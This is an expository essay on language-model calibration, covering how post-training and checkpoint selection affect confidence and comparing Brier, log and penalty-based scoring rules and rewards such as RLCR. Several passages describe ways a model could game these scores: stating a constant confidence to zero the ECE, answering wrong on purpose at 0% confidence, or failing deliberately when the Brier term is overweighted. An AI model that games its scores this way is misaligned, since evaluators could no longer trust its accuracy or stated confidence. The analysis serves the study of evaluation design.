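The last column is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct would score 0.5.

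*Know When You're Wrong* states in its abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the calibration error fell under both. Only the separation of right from wrong answers got worse, and only under DPO. The paper attributes the lower calibration errors to gains in accuracy, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it gives more correct answers with the same confidence. Higher accuracy can explain at most 2.4 of the 2.8 percentage points by which the error fell under GRPO, and at most 3.1 of the 4.6 points under DPO. For supervised fine-tuning, it can explain at most 3.8 of the 12.9 points, so the probabilities themselves must have improved a great deal.

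Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already undergone reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows which methods can repair an overconfident model, not how much GRPO or DPO would harm a calibrated one. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, including questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on such questions trains the model's confidence directly with a proper score. A developer who fine-tunes a base model on helpful example conversations should not expect the same improvement.

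The experiment does show how much sharpening matters in practice. The model looked up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25.0% to 30.6%, so only about one question in 18 had a confidence between those values. The model's confidence was at least 0.9 on about 69% of the questions, although it answered only 54% correctly without documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change in the threshold increased lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

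### Chat models with good calibration

Some chat models are well calibrated on at least some tasks. *Know When You're Wrong* tested five open models without further training, and one of them, GLM4 with 9 billion parameters, was close to calibrated on three of the four tasks with fixed answers:

| Model | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA | AG News | HellaSwag | Average of the three free-answer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
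| GLM4 9B | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.016 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.132 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.154 | 0.295 | 0.211 | 0.357 | 0.259 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.181 | 0.141 |

GLM4 was about as accurate on the four tasks as the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models, so its low calibration errors don't come from getting nearly everything right. But it was worse than three of the other four models at judging its own free-form answers. The same chat model can therefore look well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on the source of the confidence estimate. The models differ in size, data and training, so the table cannot show what GLM4's developers did differently.

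Post-training may improve calibration where a base model has learned a popular myth. Moving probability from the myth to the correct answer makes the model better calibrated to the truth, although it becomes worse calibrated to the training text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. Their general conclusion is only that post-trained models "may deviate" from cross-entropy.

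Published examples may also overstate how common severe miscalibration is, because researchers who want to fix a problem look for models that have it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for instance, tested its remedy on four aligned models chosen for their notably poor calibration, so those models aren't evidence of how well chat models in general are calibrated.

### Closed models

Comparing training stages requires token probabilities at each stage, so the recent comparisons use open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison on a commercial model unless its developer provides access to both the base model and the chat model. If a service returns only text, they also cannot test whether dividing the chat model's logits by a single temperature would repair its calibration.

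Tests like those Tian and colleagues ran can still show that a current commercial model is overconfident in its answers, but researchers would need earlier versions of the model to tell whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

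## Did the change of metric remove the pressure?

Developers who optimise only for accuracy end up damaging calibration because nobody measures it, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. The claim that a change of metric did the damage, and did it by accident, goes further. It needs six premises:

1. Perplexity penalised miscalibration.
2. Developers chose models by perplexity.
3. Accuracy does not penalise miscalibration.
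4. Accuracy replaced perplexity in choosing models.
5. Calibration fell as a result.
6. Nobody decided this.

### Training pressure and selection pressure

The training loss affects every parameter update, and large models train on trillions of tokens. An evaluation score affects models only when developers use it to choose between candidates, such as checkpoints (saved versions of one model), mixtures of training data or training methods.

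Developers can select only from the checkpoints that training has produced. If ten checkpoints have calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.15, choosing the best still leaves an error of 0.12. The choice of training method matters much more, because the method determines every later update. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. An accuracy leaderboard could therefore damage calibration indirectly, by encouraging developers to adopt reinforcement learning.

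### What the two scores penalise (premises 1 and 3)

Perplexity penalises miscalibration, but it averages over all tokens, so the penalty on a few important ones is very small. Accuracy doesn't penalise miscalibration when the evaluator takes the most probable option as the model's answer. Even so, choosing models by log loss protects calibration less than one might expect.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split a classifier's loss into a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the classifier tells the classes apart. They point out that the epoch (pass through the training data) with the lowest validation loss is a compromise that is best for neither. Here is an invented example:

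| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

A developer who chooses a checkpoint by log loss keeps epoch 20, although epoch 10 is better calibrated. One who chooses by accuracy would probably keep epoch 30, which has three times the calibration error. Berta and colleagues recommend minimising only the refinement error during training and recalibrating afterwards. Ignoring calibration when choosing a checkpoint does little harm if someone recalibrates the model later.

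### Log loss still guides pretraining (premises 2 and 4)

Developers chose base models by log loss, and they still do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10²² arithmetic operations, measured each one's log loss on held-out text, and found the model size with the lowest loss for every budget. It then extrapolated to the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

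Meta also wanted to predict benchmark accuracy before training the large model. It first fitted a line relating computing power to the log loss on the benchmark's correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. Meta used a similar method to choose the mixture of training text. Log loss therefore helped determine the model's size and training data, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration result in Meta's report on the model.

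Accuracy is noisy, which is one reason to prefer log loss. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of training. They also tested whether 25 text collections ranked in the same order when used to train small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, as when used to train models with a billion. The rankings were more reliable on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, meaning those that separated the models more widely relative to the noise (a correlation of 0.79). Among other things, they recommend replacing accuracy with a measure such as perplexity where that improves the ratio.

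Other recent work on pretraining also relies on loss-based measures. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) uses validation loss because accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures bits per byte on the reference answers to mathematics, trivia and programming questions because small models' accuracy on these questions is close to chance.

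Developers use these scores mainly to forecast accuracy and might drop them if the forecasts failed, but that doesn't weaken the pressure in the meantime. Scoring only the answer even removes the dilution, though some ways of averaging the bits introduce a bias. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct, one 4 bytes long and the other 12. If the evaluator divides each answer's bits by its own length and then averages, a model gets the best expected score by giving the short answer a probability of 0.75. Dividing the total bits by the total bytes of a fixed test set avoids this bias.

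*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* raises a second problem for the claim. It plots benchmark results against validation loss and finds that models of all sizes and training strategies fall on a single curve. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* cites a similar finding for models that share a training recipe and a tokeniser. If models with the same loss have the same accuracy, a developer who selects by accuracy instead of loss will choose the same models, apart from noise, and the switch will not affect their calibration.

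Log loss and accuracy can still disagree on a single benchmark. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) shows that evaluators calculate accuracy by comparing the probability of the correct option with the probabilities of the others. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01. If further training raises these to 0.03 and 0.04, the log loss on the correct answer falls, but the model now gets the question wrong. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), accurate forecasts therefore have to model the wrong answers too.

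### How developers choose chat models (premises 2 and 4)

In post-training, developers had largely stopped choosing models by log loss before chatbots became widely used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts, many with answers written by hired labellers. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but longer training improved human ratings and the score from the reward model, which predicts those ratings. The team chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score and measured success mainly by how often labellers preferred a model's answers.

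Developers had therefore made little use of perplexity to select chat models, so accuracy had little to replace. At this stage they selected by preference instead. Later developers gave similar reasons. *LIMA* (2023) reports that perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange rose during fine-tuning even as the answers improved, so the team picked checkpoints by hand using 50 examples. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) kept the checkpoint from the eleventh of 15 epochs because its answers did best when compared with a stronger model's. That checkpoint scored 29.8% on a public test of the same kind, compared with 16.5% for the one the team would have chosen by cross-entropy.

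Evaluations of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, usually measure whether the task succeeds. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest success rate always came from the third epoch or later.

Some researchers still use log loss at this stage. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) chose its fine-tuning epoch by validation loss. That epoch also had the highest, or tied for the highest, chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a programming problem would succeed. Varied attempts raise this chance, and overconfidence reduces variety. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that the models that scored best after fine-tuning were usually not the best after reinforcement learning, and that validation loss helped predict which models would gain most. Both papers use log loss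 as a guide to performance, not calibration.

### Did the choice of metric lower calibration? (premise 5)

The metric was most likely to do harm by itself during fine-tuning. The objective was still cross-entropy, but developers kept checkpoints from long after the held-out loss had begun to rise. Guo and colleagues' image classifier became overconfident under similar conditions.

Two papers provide some direct evidence that the choice of checkpoint matters. *TrialJev* (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. In a single run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had an ECE of 0.026, while one from 200 steps later had an ECE of 0.079. The validation set covered only 15 patients. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models over ten epochs of fine-tuning and found large changes from one epoch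 to the next in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Neither result shows how much of the overconfidence in commercial chat models comes from late checkpoints.

The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning made calibration worse and would have done so under any leaderboard. A reward for correct answers favours certainty, and the model has no access to the developer's published scores during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this explanation. In its experiments, reinforcement learning with a reward only for correctness made calibration worse. When the reward also included a proper score for the model's stated confidence, reinforcement learning improved calibration, with no change to any leaderboard.

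But reinforcement learning can't explain all of the miscalibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training with program-checked rewards made models more overconfident, but their ECEs on mathematics were all above 0.3 before that training began. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research that named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. If that is right, the rule for choosing fine-tuned checkpoints could have contributed, along with the training examples.

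### Would a published calibration score have changed anything?

Defenders of the claim that the change of metric removed the pressure can accept that the training objective damaged calibration. They can still argue that a calibration score in the main results would have given developers a reason to change the reward, strengthen the penalty for departing from the starting model, or at least adjust the temperature.

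InstructGPT offers a precedent. Reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on public benchmarks, so the team added a term to the objective:

reward − β × ln(p/b) + γ × ln p(pretraining text)

The second term is the usual penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, whose probability for the reply is b. The third, which was new, rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. The change made little difference to labellers' preferences. Here, disappointing evaluation scores led developers to change how they trained a model, as the reply requires. The new term is a log score, so it also restored some pressure towards calibration to text, although the team added it to repair the benchmark results.

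Measuring calibration alone might not have had the same effect. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss of calibration, published the plots and released the model. A calibration score affects developers' choices only if they lose something when the result is bad, such as a place on a leaderboard.

The effect of accuracy leaderboards also depends on whether better calibration lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues report that their altered reward improves both. If so, accuracy leaderboards just give developers no reason to use it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, found that existing methods that train accuracy and confidence together could not cure overconfidence without a noticeable loss of performance. In that case, accuracy leaderboards discourage developers from correcting overconfidence.

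A better reward may not be enough to calibrate a model, even for a determined developer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models state only a few, mostly high, levels of confidence before and throughout reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. If a model says "60% sure" once in 1,000 answers, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including it, so the training has almost nothing to reinforce. Wang and colleagues therefore first used supervised training to teach the models a wider range of confidence levels. This reduced calibration errors with five reinforcement-learning algorithms and left accuracy about the same.

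### Did anybody decide this? (premise 6)

Developers openly stopped using validation loss to choose chat models. The InstructGPT team knew that the loss was rising and explained why it continued training. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several other projects that chose models by reward-model scores or the quality of generated answers because validation loss could diverge from quality.

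There is much less evidence that anyone chose to give up calibration. Nine recent model reports include no calibration results, which looks like inattention, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute it to convention. InstructGPT's labellers recorded 12 properties of each answer, including hallucinations, harmful advice and whether it expressed an opinion, but none concerned whether the answer's confidence was justified. The team considered measuring honesty, but wrote that this would require comparing the model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, which nobody could infer. It measured truthfulness instead.

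Other signs suggest that people knew what they were leaving out. OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4, and HELM Lite, which was meant to be a lightweight evaluation, left out calibration.

A preference for decisive answers may also have played a part. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence, but this bias does not show that developers chose to reward confidence. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Right-or-wrong grading gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score.

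No developer is known to have set out to make models less calibrated, so in that sense nobody decided this. But at least one company knew it was happening, because it published the best-known evidence, and it went on training models by reinforcement learning.

### Should a chat model stay calibrated?

A developer could have a good reason to depart from a base model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should not hallucinate and hence "should be poorly calibrated", which follows from their lower bound on false answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that never gives a false answer must have a miscalibration of at least about 0.2 on their measure, δ.

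This δ concerns calibration to the training text. It compares the model's total probability for its likelier replies, here those above a threshold of 1/364, with their share of the text. Suppose the text always gives a date when it mentions someone's birthday, and a model has learned 80% of the birthdays it is asked about. These are three ways it could handle the rest:

| Reply about an unknown birthday | False answers | δ |
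|---|---|---|
| Each of the 365 dates with equal probability | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0.200 |
| Always "1 January" | 19.9% | 0.199 |

In the first row, no date for an unknown birthday exceeds the threshold, so only the known birthdays count, and the model and the text agree on those. In the second row, for a fifth of the questions, the model gives all its probability to a reply that never appears in the text.

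A model that always says "1 January" has practically the same δ as one that answers "I don't know", so a large δ does not show whether post-training has made a model more honest or more overconfident. The abstaining model's verbalised confidence could still be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues' argument gives developers a reason to stop a model from imitating its training text when it lacks knowledge. It does not justify overconfidence in the answers the model gives, or explain the higher calibration error in the GPT-4 plots, where the model could answer only with one of four letters and could not abstain.

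### A comparison that would separate the causes

A direct test would vary the training method and the selection rule independently. Researchers could train copies of one base model on the same problems by supervised fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness, and by reinforcement learning with a reward that includes a proper scoring rule. They would keep two checkpoints from each run, one chosen by accuracy and the other by log loss. They would then compare calibration errors at similar accuracy, using the same source of confidence throughout.

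If the fine-tuned models had ECEs near 0.03 and those trained on correctness alone had ECEs near 0.15, however the checkpoints were chosen, the training objective would explain the difference. If instead the checkpoints chosen by accuracy were much worse calibrated than those chosen by log loss from the same run, the metric would explain that difference. Developers who already save checkpoints could make this second comparison without further training.

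Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter chat model on the same mathematics problems by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's token probabilities. They measured how well the models' confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but not whether it matched how often the answers were correct.

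Confidence measured before reasoning was least useful in the model trained by reinforcement learning, which tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, confidence was most useful in that model. When Li and colleagues took a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of attempts instead of all of them, the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the fine-tuned model's fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. A full experiment would therefore have to measure confidence at more than one point.

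Work on selection rules has mostly used smaller classifiers. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) chose checkpoints of an image classifier by ECE, which improved calibration on the test images but significantly increased the number of errors. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compared several validation criteria under different training losses and left calibration-aware selection to future work.

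Even the full experiment would not show whether leaderboards influence the choice of training method, because the researchers would assign the methods themselves. To test this, one could give many teams the same base model and computing budget, then randomly assign each team to a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone or to one whose score also counts calibration. If teams on the second leaderboard more often adopted a reward like Damani and colleagues', and their models were better calibrated as a result, the metric would have affected calibration through the choice of training objective.

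## Scores that would restore the pressure

A leaderboard could count calibration by reporting a calibration error beside each accuracy, scoring the confidence that models state, or deducting points for wrong answers. Developers could also build a proper scoring rule into the reward for reinforcement learning, whatever the leaderboards measure. Some of these methods are easy to exploit without making a model's confidence any more useful.

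### A calibration column

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score and every major leaderboard to have a column for it. They also want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues examined its results, every model's accuracy was below 30% and most had calibration errors above 70%.

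The obvious measure for such a column, the ECE, is easy to game, because a model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero. A developer whose model gets 20% of an exam right could train it to write "20% sure" after every answer, and even if that figure were three points off, the ECE would be only 0.03. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out this weakness themselves. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the ECE of a model that judges other models' answers but, for the same reason, does not use the ECE to decide any comparison.

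Here is an invented model that answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of each:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 on easy questions, 0.3 on hard ones | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.150 |
| 0.99 on easy questions, 0.8 on hard ones | 60% | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.279 |

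The ECE does not distinguish the useless forecast in the first row from the useful one in the second. The AUROC does, but it is unaffected by the exaggeration in the third row, because exaggerating did not change which answers had higher confidence than others. Of the three measures, only the Brier score separates all the rows.

### Scoring the stated confidence

If a model states a confidence q, its Brier score is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong, so lower is better. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

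p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model reports its confidence honestly. A model that always states its average accuracy a gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is a convenient benchmark for judging whether stated confidence is useful.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, asked leading models of the time to answer SimpleQA questions and state their confidence. The calibration error in these results is a smoothed version of the ECE, and the last column is the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its average accuracy:

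| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.178 | 0.246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.248 |

Only GPT-5 did better than the constant. Grok 4's confidence contained some information, with an AUROC of 0.66, but its exaggeration hurt the score more than that information helped. The comparison slightly favors the constant because the models aren't given their average accuracy in advance.

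The Brier score alone is still a bad way to rank models. The term p(1 − p) is largest for answers that are right half the time and falls to zero for answers that are certain to be wrong. A model with an accuracy of 5.8% could get a score of 0.055, far better than GPT-5's, by always stating a confidence of 5.8%. A model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering every question wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

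Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score of its stated confidence and another on the log score. Both copies ended up answering almost no questions correctly in any of four question sets. When rewarded for correctness instead, the same model solved 95% of the easy problems in one of those sets.

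The log score also has a practical problem. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence has an infinite loss, so evaluators have to cap the stated confidence. Their choice of cap determines the penalty for such an answer, which is 4.6 nats with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Deducting points for errors does not require the model to state a confidence at all. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

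p − L(1 − p)

which is positive if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when L is 1, because it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. When L is 3, it should abstain, because it can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points if it answers. The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when L is 1 and 75% when L is 3. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and guessing is always worthwhile, as the proof about right-or-wrong grading showed.

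Graders can also give 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. This creates the same incentives, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the version with the penalty. Kalai and colleagues find this form easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Examiners have long deducted points from human candidates for wrong answers, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" with L equal to 1. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. Without the rule, a model may abstain at the wrong threshold only because that threshold suits a different penalty for errors. They also want the main benchmarks to use these rules because, they wrote in their 2025 announcement, a good hallucination test has little effect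 against hundreds of tests that penalise humility.

#### The test on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces false answers. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. In the method they tested, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. Each cell shows the average score without the method and then with it:

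| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

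The method lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models. The score at L = 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a ten-point loss and might reject the method.

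The second column shows that a penalty reverses that judgement even if the prompt does not mention it. Stating the rule in the prompt also raised every model's score at L = 1 without the consistency check, most of all for Grok 4, which went from 0.02 to 0.22.

The third column is weaker evidence than it looks. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that column Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains therefore come from a second attempt rather than from admitting uncertainty.

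Without the consistency check, all four models had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the prompt included the threshold.

Stating the rule also helps to show whether a model's low accuracy comes from abstaining or from knowing less. GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini under ordinary grading. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under ordinary grading had come from abstaining.

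Kalai and colleagues concede several limits. They used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the results are not a controlled comparison of the four models. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining provides no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1853". Real users rarely state a threshold, so questions without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt contains a scoring rule and keep guessing otherwise.

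A single penalty also leaves most of a model's confidence untested. At L = 3, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure, so the difference doesn't affect its score. A developer who knows the penalty only needs the model to decide correctly whether to answer.

### Averaging over every threshold

Testing every threshold at once leads back to the Brier score. Take the version in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Suppose the model states a confidence q, and the evaluator counts its answer if q is at least t and treats it as an abstention otherwise. For a correct answer, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

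∫₀^q 1 dt + ∫_q^1 t dt = q + (1 − q²)/2

For a wrong answer, the first integral is zero and the average is (1 − q²)/2. With C equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both results fit a single formula:

average score = 1/2 + 1/2 × [C − (q − C)²]

The expression in square brackets is correctness minus the Brier score. If a model states a confidence of 0.6, a correct answer scores 0.92 and a wrong one scores 0.32. Wu and colleagues derive the same result with a score that runs from −1 to 1, which removes the halves.

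These are the expected scores for an answer that really has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.635 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.680 |
| 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.670 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.604 |

The three thresholds don't separate a confidence of 0.60 from one of 0.74, but the average does. The average also takes less computation, because the model states its confidence once per answer and the benchmark doesn't have to be run separately for each penalty. However, the evaluator then decides for the model when to answer, whereas an open rubric tests whether the model makes that decision itself.

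Wu and colleagues also average over thresholds with unequal weights, proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which produces a capped version of the log score. The result also depends on whether the rule gives credit for abstaining or penalizes wrong answers. The two versions create the same incentive at any one threshold, but the penalties grow without limit as t approaches 1. Averaging the penalty version evenly therefore produces a different score, which Tan and colleagues call a Brier-log hybrid. It gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so an error at 99% confidence scores about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under correctness minus Brier.

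#### How strong the pressure would be

Correctness minus the Brier score is much harder to game than its parts. If a model is honest about an answer with probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This score rises with p, so a model never gains by giving a deliberately wrong answer, which scores at most zero. Stating the average accuracy, a, every time gives a², and a model that can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones scores higher.

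A leaderboard that used this score would still put little pressure on models that are nearly always right. Compare a model that claims certainty every time with one that states its average accuracy:

| Accuracy | Score if always 100% sure | Score if always stating the average | Accuracy at which the second kind of model ties with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.200 | 0.360 | 44.7% |
| 80% | 0.600 | 0.640 | 77.5% |
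| 95% | 0.900 | 0.903 | 94.9% |

On a hard test, correcting extreme overconfidence is worth as much as 15 percentage points of accuracy. On a test that models have almost mastered, it is worth about a tenth of a point, so developers would gain more by fixing the remaining errors. Evaluators could increase the pressure to calibrate models by giving more weight to high thresholds, as the log score does.

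### The same score as a training reward

Damani and colleagues used correctness minus the Brier score as the reward in a reinforcement learning method called RLCR. They prove that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. The proof extends to other bounded proper scores if correctness has enough weight, but not to the log score. Under correctness plus the log score, a model that states 60% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while one that gives a wrong answer and states 0% would score 0.

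They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, in which questions require combining facts from several documents, and then tested it on six other question sets as well. The classifier is a second model that estimates how likely each answer is to be correct:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
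| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone raised the calibration error on the unfamiliar sets but lowered it on HotpotQA, probably because many more of the model's confident answers were now right. The classifier also closed most of the gap without changing the reward, but it requires running a second large model. In a similar experiment on mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

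Even after RLCR training, the confidences that models stated for incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, especially on unfamiliar material.

#### The cost in accuracy

Later experiments found a larger cost. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and compared RLCR with their own method. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE on mathematics tests:

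| Model | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

The Llama model lost more than seven points of accuracy under RLCR, but on unfamiliar tasks, two of the three models were more accurate with RLCR than with training on correctness alone. In theory, giving the answer most likely to be right still maximizes the reward, so the reward's optimum cannot explain the loss. The loss more likely reflects the difficulty of learning two things at once.

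RL-ARC makes the model state a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. It takes the RLCR reward and subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² for a correct answer, or of r² for a wrong one. Lee and Lee intend this to discourage high confidence in answers that rest on bad reasoning. But the extra term means that honesty no longer earns the most. If both multiples equal λ, the best report for an answer with probability p of being right is

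q = p/(1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ at 0.5, a model that is right 60% of the time should state a confidence of about 54%. A small push towards underconfidence may well help models that start out overconfident, so part of RL-ARC's improvement could come from this bias rather than from better judgement of the reasoning.

#### When giving up pays

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier score counts double, an honest answer scores p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A model that is less than 50% sure then scores higher by failing on purpose. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, the threshold is about 65%.

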